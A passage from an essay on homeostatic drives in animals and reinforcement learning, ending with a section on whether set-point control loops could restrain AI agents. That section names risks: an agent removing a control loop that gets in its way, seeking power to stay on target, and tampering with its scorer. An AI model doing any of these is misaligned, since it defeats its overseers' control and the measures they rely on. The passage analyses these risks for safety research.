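The reward for the same meal shrinks and then turns negative, whereas PAR's reward levels off but never falls as the score rises. The set point does not move. As the body uses up energy, food becomes rewarding again without the agent having to forget anything. Gershman points out that if hunger is treated as part of the environment's state, the reward function is fixed and ordinary reinforcement learning applies.

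Evidence from people and other animals does not always separate these mechanisms. People who eat the same food repeatedly enjoy it less and eat less of it, which could reflect a satisfied need, a weaker response to a familiar taste, or both. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* notes that reinforcement theory predicts that a repeated reward will increase the behaviour that produces it, whereas habituation theory predicts that the response to a repeated stimulus will decline. In animal research, more frequent reinforcement has consistently led to more responses, so any decline in a reward's effect has to be found within that broader pattern.

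Salt appetite is a clearer example of a drive. Animals that had always avoided very salty water sought it out the first time they were short of salt. They had never learned from experience that salt was good in that condition, so repeated reward cannot explain the change.

### Could such loops restrain an AI?

Some writers on AI safety hope that artificial agents could have similar drives. A person who has eaten enough stops looking for food, but an agent that maximises a score has no such stopping point. An agent with a goal it can satisfy should have less reason to gather power or push a flawed proxy to extremes. In animals, even insects, fairly simple circuits adjust the strength of such drives. Developers might therefore be able to build outer control loops that strengthen or weaken an AI's objectives, correct a reward that proves wrong, or make the agent more cautious when it is uncertain.

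The technical obstacle is that a trained policy is fitted to one reward and normally has to be retrained if the reward changes. One suggestion is to learn a separate value function for each of several basic rewards. For a fixed policy, the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of the separate values, so an agent could re-evaluate its actions as soon as the weights change. But the best policy usually changes with the weights too, and the sum still gives values for the old policy.

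Combining policies directly can also go wrong. A driver who could turn left or right at a junction should not steer halfway between the two. The system has to commit to one plan, for instance by choosing one at random and suppressing the other.

Others doubt that flexible drives need a special algorithm. If the policy can observe how hungry the agent is, ordinary training can teach it to look for food only when hungry. Without that observation, a change in hunger appears as an unexplained change in rewards, which the agent has to discover by trial and error. Letting the policy observe internal states works for states that occur in training, but it does not explain the animals' immediate interest in salt.

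The safety claim is speculative, and human behaviour is doubtful evidence for it. People follow hunger and thirst quite reliably, but their concern for others is much more variable, and concern for others is what an AI would need. People also interfere with their own drives, for instance by taking drugs, and an agent able to modify itself might remove a control loop that got in its way. An agent with a satisfiable goal could still seek power, since many of the plans that reach a target may involve acquiring resources, and the agent may want more of them to make sure that it stays on target.

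A set point also applies only to what the system measures. An agent that must keep a proxy score at 10 has no reason to raise it to 100, but tampering with the scorer may still be the easiest way to keep it at 10.
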